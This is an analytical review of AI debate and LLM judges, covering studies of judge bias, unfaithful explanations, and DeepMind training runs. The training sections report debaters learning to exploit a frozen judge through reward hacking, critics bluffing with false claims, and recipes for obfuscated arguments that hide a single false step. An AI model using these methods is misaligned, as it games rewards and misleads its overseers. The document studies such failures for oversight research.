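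### AI models as auditors

Human auditors are slow, so developers will probably want an AI model to do some of this work. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested how well AI models grade explanations of decisions whose true grounds a program can work out. The decisions were denials under written rules, such as those for US housing benefits and access to computer systems. Twenty AI models wrote the explanations.

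In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets of more than $100,000 and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualified them. The model Gemma-4-12B gave only the assets as the reason for the denial. That reason was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be denied again because of the home.

Three AI graders each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5. When Arunkumar asked whether the reasons were true, they gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. Most explanations did name a true reason, but the graders could hardly pick out the ones that didn't. Given one explanation with a true reason and one without, they would rate the true one higher only 54–56% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing.

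Arunkumar also asked the graders whether changing exactly the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved. Given one explanation that would work and one that would not, GPT-6 Luna would now rate the right one higher 97% of the time, Gemma-4-31B 92% and Qwen3.8-27B 67%. Asking about a definite outcome helped a great deal, but Qwen3.8-27B was still a poor grader, which could only be found by checking against the exact program.

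An AI auditor of debate verdicts should probably get similarly specific questions. An auditor can more easily give general approval when asked "Are the judge's reasons correct?" than when asked "Does Alice reply to O3 in round 2?" or "If O3 were sound, could the judge still accept Alice's answer?" Nobody seems to have tested this on debate verdicts.

The same study offers some support for making a judge cover every objection. When Arunkumar told the models to name every rule that caused the denial, the share of explanations with enough facts to change the outcome rose by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve. But in these longer explanations, most of the smaller models also cited more facts unrelated to the denial. A judge that rejects Alice's answer because of O3 alone can mislead readers in the same way as the housing explanation. If O2 also stands,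 a reply to O3 will not make her answer acceptable.

### Whether the reasons produced the decision

An auditor cannot tell from reading a verdict whether its reasons produced the decision. The Chinese judges studied by Liu and Li, for example, hid an improper influence behind respectable legal points. To detect such an influence, researchers change something that should not matter and check whether the verdict or the reasons change.

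Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five small open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged pairs of summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, one AI model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were almost equally good. The researchers labelled one summary as the work of an AI model and the other as the work of an older kind of summarising program, then swapped the labels, replaced them with meaningless badges or removed them.

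In one test, the judges decided with one set of labels and then saw the labels reversed. Judges that gave only a verdict and a short explanation changed their verdict in 76–85% of cases. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first made little difference (76–82%).

A stricter procedure, called Proof-Before-Preference, reduced the changes to 5–22%. The judge first had to write notes on each criterion, supported by quotations. It then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without changing the notes or adding evidence, before giving a verdict.

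Part of this improvement came from ties. Without labels, judges using the strict procedure called 82–94% of the pairs equal, while judges giving a simple verdict almost never did. But ties cannot explain all of it, because judges that considered the criteria without fixing their notes also called 71–84% of unlabelled pairs equal and still changed most of their verdicts when the labels changed.

Considering the criteria without fixing the notes could even make judges more biased towards length. Padding one summary with redundant text moved 9–14% of these judges' verdicts towards the longer summary, compared with 4–11% for judges giving a simple verdict and at most 2% under the strict procedure. This is a good reason not to let a debate judge change its replies to the objections once it has chosen an answer.

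Tapwal and colleagues also conclude that the explanations followed the labels, but their evidence is weaker. When the labels changed and the verdict did not, the old and new explanations differed by an average of 0.75–0.81, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). Taken literally, this means that two explanations of the same verdict had largely opposite meanings, which is hard to believe. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines. A judge might also reword its explanation after any change to the prompt, however trivial.

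A second measurement tested whether the explanations' wording leaned towards the summary that the label favoured, with a score of 0.5 meaning that it leaned neither way. Mistral-7B scored about 0.43, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.25–0.35 and the other three judges scored no more than 0.10, so even Mistral's score is not clear evidence that the labels influenced its wording. The researchers report no margins of error for any of these results. Their study gives much better evidence that labels changed the verdicts than that labels changed the reasons.

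Reasoning models also leave out things that influence them. Tapwal and colleagues cite 2025 research by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that these models rarely disclosed a hint even when it had clearly affected their answer. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites evidence that reasoning models sometimes settle on an answer before writing much of their reasoning. Models have changed considerably since 2025, so these findings may not apply to the newest ones.

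A developer could measure how often a debate judge discloses an influence on its verdicts. Suppose the developer has the judge decide the same 400 debates twice, the second time with an added sentence saying that most readers preferred Alice. If the sentence changes the winner in 40 debates and the judge acknowledges its influence in only six of those verdicts, the disclosure rate is 15%. The developer would also need to run the judge twice on the unaltered debates to see how many winners change by chance, because a model's output can vary from run to run.

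### Information that the verdict leaves out

Researchers can also examine a judge's activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output, if the model is open. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied such models. One of its tests used LLMBar, a collection of paired answers that includes a set designed so that the more polished answer is worse. On that set, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

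The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the human labels from each judge's activations. The probes were right 84.6% of the time on average, but much of this success could be superficial, because always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9% on the same set. After the researchers controlled for length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained some information about the better answer that the verdicts did not reflect.

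Mukherjee and Sitaram have evidence that the judges' activations contain information about the right answer and that changing the activations can change the verdict. They have no evidence that the judges used this information when deciding, so their results do not show that the judges "knew" the right answer and concealed it. The judges in these tests gave only a winner, so the study did not test whether a judge's written reasons would match its activations.

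A probe is useful to an auditor mainly as a warning that a verdict may be wrong, and it works even when the judge names only a winner. But it requires access to the judge's activations and a set of cases that people have already labelled. It also gives no advantage on some tasks, such as scoring one answer at a time against a list of criteria. The auditor can't use the warning to identify which objection the judge mishandled, as they could with a faulty reply in a written verdict.

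### Justification and cause

Suppose the judge chose Alice because she spoke first, but the judge then wrote sound replies to all of Bob's objections. A reader who has checked those replies has good grounds for accepting Alice's answer. The judge's bias does not weaken the replies, just as a proof is no less valid if its author wrote it to win a bet.

The piano verdict gave reasons about promises and the dead, but the judge actually chose the winner because that debater spoke first. In the next debate, the judge will probably choose the first speaker again, even if that speaker is wrong, and a reader could not have predicted this from the verdict. Published reasons help predict the judge's next decision only if they are faithful, meaning that they are the ones that produced the last decision.

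Someone acting on a single answer therefore most needs a sound justification. A developer who uses thousands of verdicts, most of which nobody will read, to reward debaters has more need to know what determines the judge's decisions.

In practice, the two needs overlap. An auditor who checks three of ten replies has to trust the other seven. Whether those seven are sound depends on how the judge usually works, so they are much like a new case.

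A long record of correct verdicts predicts a judge's next verdict fairly well, even if the judge never explains its decisions, but it predicts poorly when a debate is unlike those in the record. If the judge's reasons are faithful, an auditor can use them to work out which changes to a debate should alter the verdict and which should not.

Wang, who writes about using AI to explain human decisions, warns that a system could predict a person's choice and then attach a plausible story to it without having found out why the person made it. A debate judge's stated reasons could have the same problem. To test whether they help predict its decisions, researchers could give a second model the transcript and the winner and ask it to write the reasons. One group of readers would see the judge's own reasons, and another would see the second model's. Both groups would then predict what the judge will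 decide when, say, O3 is missing from the debate. If the judge's own reasons do not lead to better predictions, they probably contain no extra information about how it decides.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* examines how far a person can assess an AI model's claim by questioning the model, without seeing inside it or learning how it reached the claim. Each check that the claim passes counts as evidence. The person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails and accepts it once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance.

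In the paper's example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict will fail with a probability of at least 1/J, regardless of the model's defence of it. With ten requirements, that is at least 10% per check. More checks make the organiser less likely to accept a bad schedule, but more likely to reject a good one by mistake. If each check passes a good schedule 98% of the time, the schedule will pass all ten checks only about 82% of the time.

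This result supports the view that a person can safely accept an answer without knowing what caused it, but it holds only when the claim being checked is definitely true or false and each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim. "Alice replies to O3 in round 2" meets both conditions. "Anna wrongs her dead father" probably does not, because nobody can say how likely a false answer is to survive an auditor's inspection of three philosophical replies. The guarantee therefore applies much better to the checks on coverage and citations than to the check on whether each step follows.

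In simulations on difficult exam questions, one AI model questioned another about its answers. The answers that the second model left unchanged were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### The Rootclaim debate

In 2024 a debate between people on the origin of COVID-19 produced two long written decisions, which the losing side then criticised. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, had developed a method called Rootclaim for estimating how likely disputed claims are. It uses Bayesian reasoning, which starts with initial odds and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on it. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, accepted and argued that the virus came from animals.

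Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes the debate in detail. The two sides agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, who had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. In each of the three sessions, the judges had three hours to question the debaters. Both judges decided for Miller.

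Van Treuren's decision ran to about 10,000 words and Stansifer's to more than 30,000. Reading both at an ordinary speed takes under three hours, while the video of the debate runs about fifteen. But a reader would still have to watch the debate to find out whether the judges had missed an argument.

Both decisions included a probability calculation, and much of Wilf's criticism was about these calculations. The earliest known cluster of cases was at a seafood market where traders sold live animals. Miller argued that if the virus had leaked from a laboratory, there was only a one in 10,000 chance that it would first show up at the market. Wilf replied that such an extreme figure ignores the chance that the argument behind it is mistaken. He said he had allowed for this in his own figures by using a one in 20 chance that an unusual feature of the virus would evolve naturally, when he could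 have claimed one in a million.

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that when the judges could not decide between the two sides, "their result was some average of the two". As a simplified example, suppose Miller says that the market evidence favours an animal origin by a factor of 10,000, and Wilf says it favours neither side. The geometric mean of 10,000 and 1 is 100. Suppose also that Wilf says the unusual feature favours a leak by a factor of 20, and Miller says it favours neither side. The geometric mean is then about 4.5. A judge who split the difference both times would favour an animal origin by about 22 to 1, simply because Miller had used the larger number.

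Readers could test this complaint because the judges published their figures. For each piece of evidence, readers could see whether a judge's number lay between the two debaters' numbers and whether the judge gave an independent reason for it. If the judges had announced only that Miller won, nobody could have checked Wilf's claim that they had split the difference.

The judges, however, denied that the calculations had decided the matter. Stansifer, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, wrote that he was not convinced his calculation was "even an appropriate way" to estimate the odds. He included it because it seemed fair to try one after criticising Rootclaim's at length. Van Treuren tried both intuitive reasoning and a calculation, and was relieved when they agreed. He thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because they still rely on intuition to choose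 the data and values, where it is harder to see.

Wilf's complaint may therefore fairly criticize part of the published justification without identifying what caused the decision. If the judges' account is right, correcting the numbers would not have changed the winner. But their account is itself a stated reason, and readers cannot confirm it. Van Treuren's relief raises the same problem, since only he could say whether a conflict between his two methods would have led him to change his conclusion or his inputs.

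The debaters' numbers could also be misleading. Miller once multiplied about twenty factors together to get a tiny probability of a leak. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, the blogger accepted that Miller's most extreme odds were pure trolling and regretted that many readers had held them against him. The blogger is not a neutral reporter, because he began near 50–50 and ended at 90–10 in favour of an animal origin.

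There is no answer key to show whether the judges were right. A group of experienced forecasters who studied the question around the same time put the probability of an animal origin at about 75%. Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, calculated odds of 14,900 to 1 in favour of a leak by multiplying four factors: 2.3, 20, 27 and 12. Anyone can confirm the multiplication, but the factors are harder to check. The factor of 12, for example, comes from the pattern of infections among the market's vendors, which Levin counts as evidence for a leak. To check it, an auditor would have to reopen the argument about the market that divided Wilf and Miller.

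## What happens to the judge's reasons when debaters are trained against it

Wilf and Miller argued their case once, but debaters in training face the same judge thousands of times, so they can learn to win by triggering its systematic errors instead of by being right. This is called judge exploitation. It is a form of reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted the reward to measure.

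Writing out reasons might protect a judge from exploitation by making it look at each argument. But the debaters might learn to influence the reasons along with the verdict. The 2026 DeepMind experiment provides some evidence on both possibilities, although it was not designed to test written reasons.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a single model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both Alice, the solver, and Bob, her critic, on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout training. It could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, much as a new AI model might surpass an older one that supervises its training.

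The researchers compared three kinds of training. In the baseline, the judge read only Alice's solution, and in debate it also read Bob's critique. In the third, a program replaced the judge and rewarded Alice whenever her final answer matched the answer key, which gave a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

On problems outside the training set, Alice's accuracy peaked at 77.3% with the answer key, 74.7% with debate and 72.6% in the baseline. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The gain from debate is small, at about two percentage points, and the answer-key figure comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had a higher peak than the baseline, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

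The larger difference came after the peak, when Alice's accuracy fell in the baseline while her reward kept rising. With debate, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer without an answer key would see only the reward, so they would not know when to stop the baseline training.

Some of debate's stability may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to a quarter of its baseline. Only half of each batch trained Alice. They also matched players from different stages of the debate run against each other and found little sign that either player was still improving after about 40% of the training. This suggests the debaters had stabilized, though a much longer run might still have ended in exploitation.

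### Measuring the judge's decline

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its decisions match the answer key. TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, and TN is the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it approves, and FN is the number of correct ones it rejects. The formula is:

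MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A score of 1 means that every decision is right, 0 means that the decisions are unrelated to the truth, and −1 means that every decision is wrong. Here is an invented example in which Alice solves 70 of 100 problems, both early and late in training:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions approved | 65 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
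| Wrong solutions approved | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 74% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.63 | 0.29 |

Alice's reward rises even though she doesn't solve more problems. The judge's accuracy falls only moderately because most of her solutions are correct anyway, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls by more than half.

Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as evidence of reward hacking. MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer under debate. It can also fall without reward hacking, because a better Alice makes mistakes that are harder to spot. But this cannot explain the later part of the baseline, when Alice was getting worse.

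### From 3,000 words to 500

During the baseline training, the judge's visible response shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its evaluations became more superficial. It copied Alice's steps and accepted claims she had not justified, as when it approved her answer of 128 to the problem about the secretary's letters.

The judge was frozen and its instructions stayed the same, so Alice's writing must have caused this change. Alice had learned to write solutions that the judge checked less carefully, and the judge wrote a sixth as much as a result. A developer who tests a judge's reasons before training debaters against it therefore cannot assume that the reasons will stay as thorough.

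The shorter responses may not have caused the wrong verdicts. Alice's writing could have both shortened the judge's responses and made the judge easier to persuade. In that case, a minimum length would only have produced 3,000-word responses that still agreed with Alice.

Under debate, the judge kept working step by step through Alice's solution and Bob's critique. It had been instructed to assess the critique, so some of this difference was to be expected. The researchers based their description on a partly automated reading of the transcripts and did not give word counts for the debate judge. Their evidence that debate kept the judge's decisions accurate is stronger than their evidence about how it affected the judge's writing.

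They also tried to help the judge without a critic by making Alice write her solution in short, numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the baseline. Showing the judge two solutions side by side also led to faster exploitation. The numbered steps were in Alice's solution rather than the verdict, but the result is a reason to doubt that a tidy format will make a judge more careful.

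### An objection and its answer

In one transcript from about 60% of the way through debate training, the judge handles an objection well. The problem is to find every x for which log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence.

Alice writes y for log₂ x, which turns the terms into y, 1 + y/2 and (2 + y)/3. In a geometric sequence, the square of the middle term equals the product of the other two. This gives y² − 4y − 12 = 0, so y is 6 or −2, and x is 64 or 1/4. Alice says the rule about squares requires a nonzero first term, so she separately checks x = 1, where the first term is zero. The sequence is then 0, 1, 2/3, which is not geometric.

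Bob objects that Alice contradicts herself. She says the rule requires a nonzero first term, but she applies it to every value of y and even uses it to reject x = 1. He concludes that she has not proved that 64 and 1/4 are the only answers.

The judge quotes Bob's objection piece by piece. It agrees that Alice applied the equation to every y but denies that this matters, and readers can check its reasoning with school algebra. If the first term is zero, multiplying it by any ratio gives zero, so the second term cannot be 1. The case x = 1 therefore adds no solution, and the equation has only the two roots that Alice found.

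The verdict is still poorly written. The judge repeats the same checks several times and calls Bob's premise a misunderstanding before agreeing with it. Kenton and colleagues chose this transcript to illustrate a failed bluff by Bob, so it does not show how often the judge replied this well. The judge did so without a rule requiring a reply to each objection, so such a rule might mainly have made the verdict shorter and clearer.

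### A judge with fifty words

In another set of runs, the judge had no chain of thought and had to keep its visible response under fifty words. This weakened judge was much easier to exploit under debate than the standard one. Bob mostly bluffed, including by making false claims about what Alice had written, and these bluffs easily swayed the judge.

Letting Alice reply to Bob partly made up for this weakness. The weakened judge's MCC held up better with her rebuttal than with Bob's critique alone, and Alice's accuracy came close to the level she reached under debate with the standard judge. In its short responses, the judge also returned to discussing the mathematical details. Like Bob, however, Alice became more emphatic and accusatory in her rebuttals. The extra round did not help the standard judge.

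The researchers removed the judge's hidden reasoning and shortened its visible response at the same time. Either change could have caused the damage, so the result doesn't show that a judge needs room to write its reasons. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train debaters against four judges, one for each combination of hidden reasoning (with or without) and response length (short or long). If a judge with hidden reasoning and a fifty-word limit did as well as the standard judge, the length of the visible response would matter little for reliability.

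A judge can sometimes reply properly to a debater's point in fifty words. In one debate before the weakened judge, the problem gave the equations y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ, and Bob told the judge to check Alice's work on the derivative of a function. The judge correctly chose Alice, but its only reply to Bob was that his critique "offers no valid challenge to this calculation", so a reader cannot tell whether it checked the derivative. The judge could have written that the derivative did not matter, because Alice had found x and y by ordinary algebra and her values satisfied both equations.

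### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer arguments. In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, she has little to gain from solving the problem.

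The researchers contained this by limiting Bob's visible critique, but not his hidden reasoning, to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing his reward if he went over. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable. They did not test higher limits in the main experiment, and 150 words is not known to be a safe maximum for other judges or subjects.

Word limits would make a reasoned verdict much easier to write, although some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. Bob's instructions were to make one decisive point, so the judge usually had a single objection to answer. If a critic with no word limit raised twenty objections, the verbosity problem would return, and the judge's own rules would require it to discuss every one.

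The default prompt called Bob an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, but this did little to restrain him. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because his reward was higher when the judge rejected Alice's answer. He often pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of the problem. The quibbles sometimes won him a few of the judge's eight votes, though rarely a majority.

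Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary trials allowing draws did no better than the baseline, and some did worse. They mention this only briefly, so it is weak evidence against letting a judge leave a debate undecided, but it suggests that a developer should test a "neither" option during training before relying on it.

Trials with a critic that did not learn were equally disappointing, which the researchers took as a sign that Bob, the critic, has to train alongside Alice. But they also cite Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by selecting the best of several attempts and found that optimising the critic added little. If an untrained critic is enough, developers could avoid teaching it to exploit the judge.

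In similar research at about the same time, Wells and colleagues found that critics learned to win with spurious critiques, while solutions became more accurate. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues used easier mathematics problems, most of which their starting model could already solve, and limited the length of the model's reasoning. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why exploitation got worse in only one of them.

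Solutions can improve even while the judge gets worse. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. The judge is now mistaken about most correct solutions, but Alice's expected reward is still four times as high when she is right. Similarly, when Kenton and colleagues told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, the judge's decisions got worse, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same.

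This may be acceptable for the DeepMind team, because after training they keep only Alice's first response and discard Bob and the judge. But someone who wants to rely on the judge's verdicts should not take Alice's improvement as evidence that the verdicts are sound.

### Juries and shared mistakes

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argues that debaters can steer a dispute towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy. A jury works if its members make different mistakes, but combining their votes can make the result worse if they share a bias.

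Suppose jurors vote independently and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority of a three-juror panel is then right about 78% of the time, and the majority of a seven-juror panel about 87%. But if a shared bias lowers each juror's chance to 40% on a certain kind of question, the majority is right only 35% of the time with three jurors and 29% with seven. Debaters trained against the jury have an incentive to look for such questions.

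Carro and colleagues tested groups of three to seven judges, without training the debaters. The best result for humans came from groups using weighted voting, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But that gain of about 19 points was close to the 16 or so that single judges had gained, so using groups may have added very little. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges.

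In discussions among similar judges, minorities gave up an initially right answer more often than they corrected an initially wrong one, even when the minority with the right answer had been more confident. In diverse groups, the pattern reversed. If judges have to write reasons, they should probably write them before they see one another's views.

Written reasons would also help an auditor recognise shared mistakes. If three jurors vote for Alice, the auditor cannot tell from the votes alone whether they found three separate grounds or all accepted the same unsupported step. The eight votes in the DeepMind experiment are an extreme case because they all came from one model, so a unanimous vote may only reflect a mistake that the model makes consistently.

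### Making the judge answer first

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that models can learn to exploit a judge that has no answer key and hears from no opponent. It argues that a stronger judge or a more varied panel does not solve this when checking an answer is harder than finding a plausible one. It proposes that the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's.

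A judge that approved only answers matching its own would be harder to persuade, since a wrong solution would succeed only if the judge had made the same mistake. But the judge in the DeepMind experiment solved only about two-thirds of the problems, so under this rule it would reject many correct answers.

A judge that answers objections does not always need its own answer to the problem. In one DeepMind debate, Alice based her solution on the claim that three positive numbers whose product is 1 could have a sum of about 3.62, which she thought was the smallest value the problem allowed. Bob objected that the numbers could not reach this value. The judge confirmed the objection by showing that all three numbers would have to be equal, which would make each of them 1 and their sum 3. The judge correctly rejected Alice's answer without ever finding the right one.

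A developer could combine the two methods by having the judge record its own answer first, then reply to the objections and explain any disagreement between its first answer and its verdict. Nobody seems to have trained debaters against such a judge.

### Who sees the reasons, and what they earn

In the DeepMind experiment, neither Alice nor Bob saw what the judge wrote. They learned only from the rewards, and the baseline Alice still learned to exploit the judge. Hiding the judge's reasons from debaters may therefore slow exploitation, but it will not prevent it.

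Hiding the judge's reasons may also hold back an honest critic. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob using an answer key. He learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. Perhaps the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy. Written reasons could show Bob that the judge had misread his point, but they would be equally useful to a dishonest critic. A cautious choice would be to withhold the reasons during training and show them to the losing debater only when an auditor reviews a verdict.

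A developer also has to decide whether the judge's reasons should directly affect the debaters' reward. Suppose Bob received 0.1 for every objection that the judge accepted or left unresolved. Ten vague complaints could then earn him as much as winning the debate, which would encourage him to make them. Rewarding debaters only for winning is safer, since the replies then affect reward only by changing who wins.

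Rewarding the judge for good reasons would require training it, and someone or something would have to rate its reasons. The judge could then learn to exploit the rater. When Arunkumar asked AI graders whether the reasons were true, they approved most explanations, so a general quality rating would be a weak training target. A program could instead reward accurate quotations, but the judge might learn to include accurate quotations that are irrelevant.

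Even if the reasons bring no other benefit, a developer can use them to notice that something has gone wrong. In the baseline, the judge's responses visibly shrank, which a developer could see without an answer key, while the rising reward made training look successful. But length alone is a poor warning sign, because the weakened judge's responses got shorter in every version of the experiment, including the one with a rebuttal, where the judge held up best.

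Reading samples of verdicts throughout training would give a better warning. An auditor could count how often the judge checks something for itself, cites a passage that does not exist or dismisses an objection without giving a reason. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model's weaknesses as a judge are similar across many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. If they are right, a fault that debaters exploit should recur across verdicts, and a modest sample would probably reveal it.

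The developer should also include some problems with known answers, because an exploited judge may keep writing replies that look careful. If the judge's MCC on those problems falls while the auditor finds nothing wrong with the replies, the audit is missing something. If the MCC and the replies both get worse, the developer should pause training and look for the cause. A penalty for suspicious verdicts might only teach the debaters to produce the same errors with better-looking reasons.

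## How a reasoned verdict can itself fail

A written verdict can be wrong even if nobody has trained debaters to exploit the judge. A judge that must answer every objection has more chances to make mistakes, and a full set of replies may convince readers that it has resolved objections it only responded to.

### Ten replies and one answer

Suppose a judge has to answer ten objections in a verdict and has a 95% chance of answering each one correctly, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten answers are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty objections, it drops to about 36%.

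The judge's decision can be much more accurate than its written reasoning, because a mistake about a minor objection usually doesn't change the decision. Suppose only three of the ten objections would defeat Alice's answer if sound. If her answer is right, the judge accepts it whenever the judge assesses those three correctly, which happens 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. If her answer is wrong because one of the three is sound, the judge accepts it only by missing that objection and correctly dismissing the other two. This happens 0.05 × 0.95² ≈ 4.5% of the time, so the judge rejects her wrong answer about 95% of the time.

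The judge in this example makes most of its mistakes by rejecting correct answers. The more serious objections there are, the worse this gets.

The 60% figure also assumes that errors are independent. If a single misunderstanding affects either all ten replies or none, 95% of verdicts will have no errors and the other 5% will be wrong throughout.

Researchers should therefore score the text and the answer separately. To check whether a faulty reply mattered, they can reverse that one disposition and repeat the coherence calculation for the verdict. In the piano debate, a bad reply to O3, that a wrong needs a victim who exists, could reverse the answer, while a bad reply to the remark that Anna's father played poorly would not change it.

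A judge can also answer every objection correctly and still choose the wrong side. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people about physics problems in which a dishonest debater made claims that were each true but misleading together. The honest debater had to pick one claim to attack, but none was false. The researchers responded by adding a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything said so far. A reasoned verdict could end with the same question, so that the judge also has to consider the argument as a whole.

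### A flaw that nobody can find

A judge that must resolve every objection will sometimes invent a resolution, which is called forced closure. This may have happened in the 2026 programming study, where a judge told to supply its own counterexample rejected a correct program for a nonexistent fault.

The hardest cases are what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a false conclusion and very few faulty steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can find a faulty step.

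Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. The honest debater cites a reliable test for primes. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because a judge could see how different the two arguments are. But they could construct obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for every physics question they had been studying.

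A dishonest debater can follow a recipe in formal logic. He supports a false claim with two new claims, only one of which is false, and chooses them so that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then splits each of those in two. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false. A judge who checks twenty of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding it.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report a case from their 2019 experiments at OpenAI. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure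 that this argument was wrong but could not say why.

If the judge in this debate had to either accept the Bernoulli argument or name the mistake in it, it would probably make up a mistake. The judge should be able to write "unresolved" instead, and add that the argument conflicts with the one about perpetual motion.

The judge also needs a rule on who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if a point remains unresolved. In the 2019 experiments, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not identify a flaw. This rule favors a debater with an obfuscated argument. The opposite rule is no better, because Bob could then defeat any long, honest argument by insisting that it must have a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano point out that a judge can hardly tell the honest argument from the obfuscated one. Every step it checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost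 every step it checks in the dishonest one.

A better rule would depend on how the argument is built. If a debater relies on a long chain of steps in which one error is fatal, and the opponent disputes the chain without finding an error, the first debater should lose the point. Some true answers will fail under this rule, but it gives debaters a reason to look for arguments that could survive a mistake or two.

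Unresolved points can depend on each other, and the judge should note this in the verdict. In the RSA-2048 example, a judge might give each of the dishonest debater's two claims a 50% chance of being true and list both as unresolved. A reader might then infer a 25% chance that both are true, when they cannot both be true. Barnes and Christiano solve this by having debaters estimate each claim's probability on the assumption that the earlier claims are true, so the first claim gets 50% and the second gets 0%.

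The judge may write "unresolved" whenever an objection is difficult. Developers could require it to state what evidence or argument would settle the point. They could also count how often it leaves a point open in test debates where the correct reply is known.

### Objections that cost less than their replies

Bob might need 15 words to raise an objection that takes the judge 60 words to answer. Twenty such objections would take him 300 words to raise and the judge 1,200 to answer, and all of them could be true. In the early OpenAI debates, judges had trouble keeping track of which objections a debater had addressed. A written list solves that problem but doesn't reduce the work of answering the objections.

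Barnes and colleagues later adopted rules that took most of this work away from the judge. In each round, a debater could raise any number of objections totaling up to 250 characters. The opponent conceded or challenged each one. A conceded objection became part of the opponent's argument, and one of the challenged objections became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate based on the final round. If Bob raised three objections, the judge might have to rule on only one.

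The tight limit made it harder for debaters to be precise. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, "its displacement increases", and the water spills over. "Its displacement" could mean that of the ice alone, which does increase, or that of the ice and air together, which does not. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the point under attack. A scholastic master would have distinguished the two meanings, but the honest debater had trouble explaining the difference in so few words.

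The researchers' solution was cross-examination. The honest debater could question a copy of the dishonest debater from the moment it first made the claim, before it knew which part of its argument would be attacked. Developers can save such a copy when the debaters are AIs. A judge writing a reasoned verdict could quote the copy's answer when drawing the distinction.

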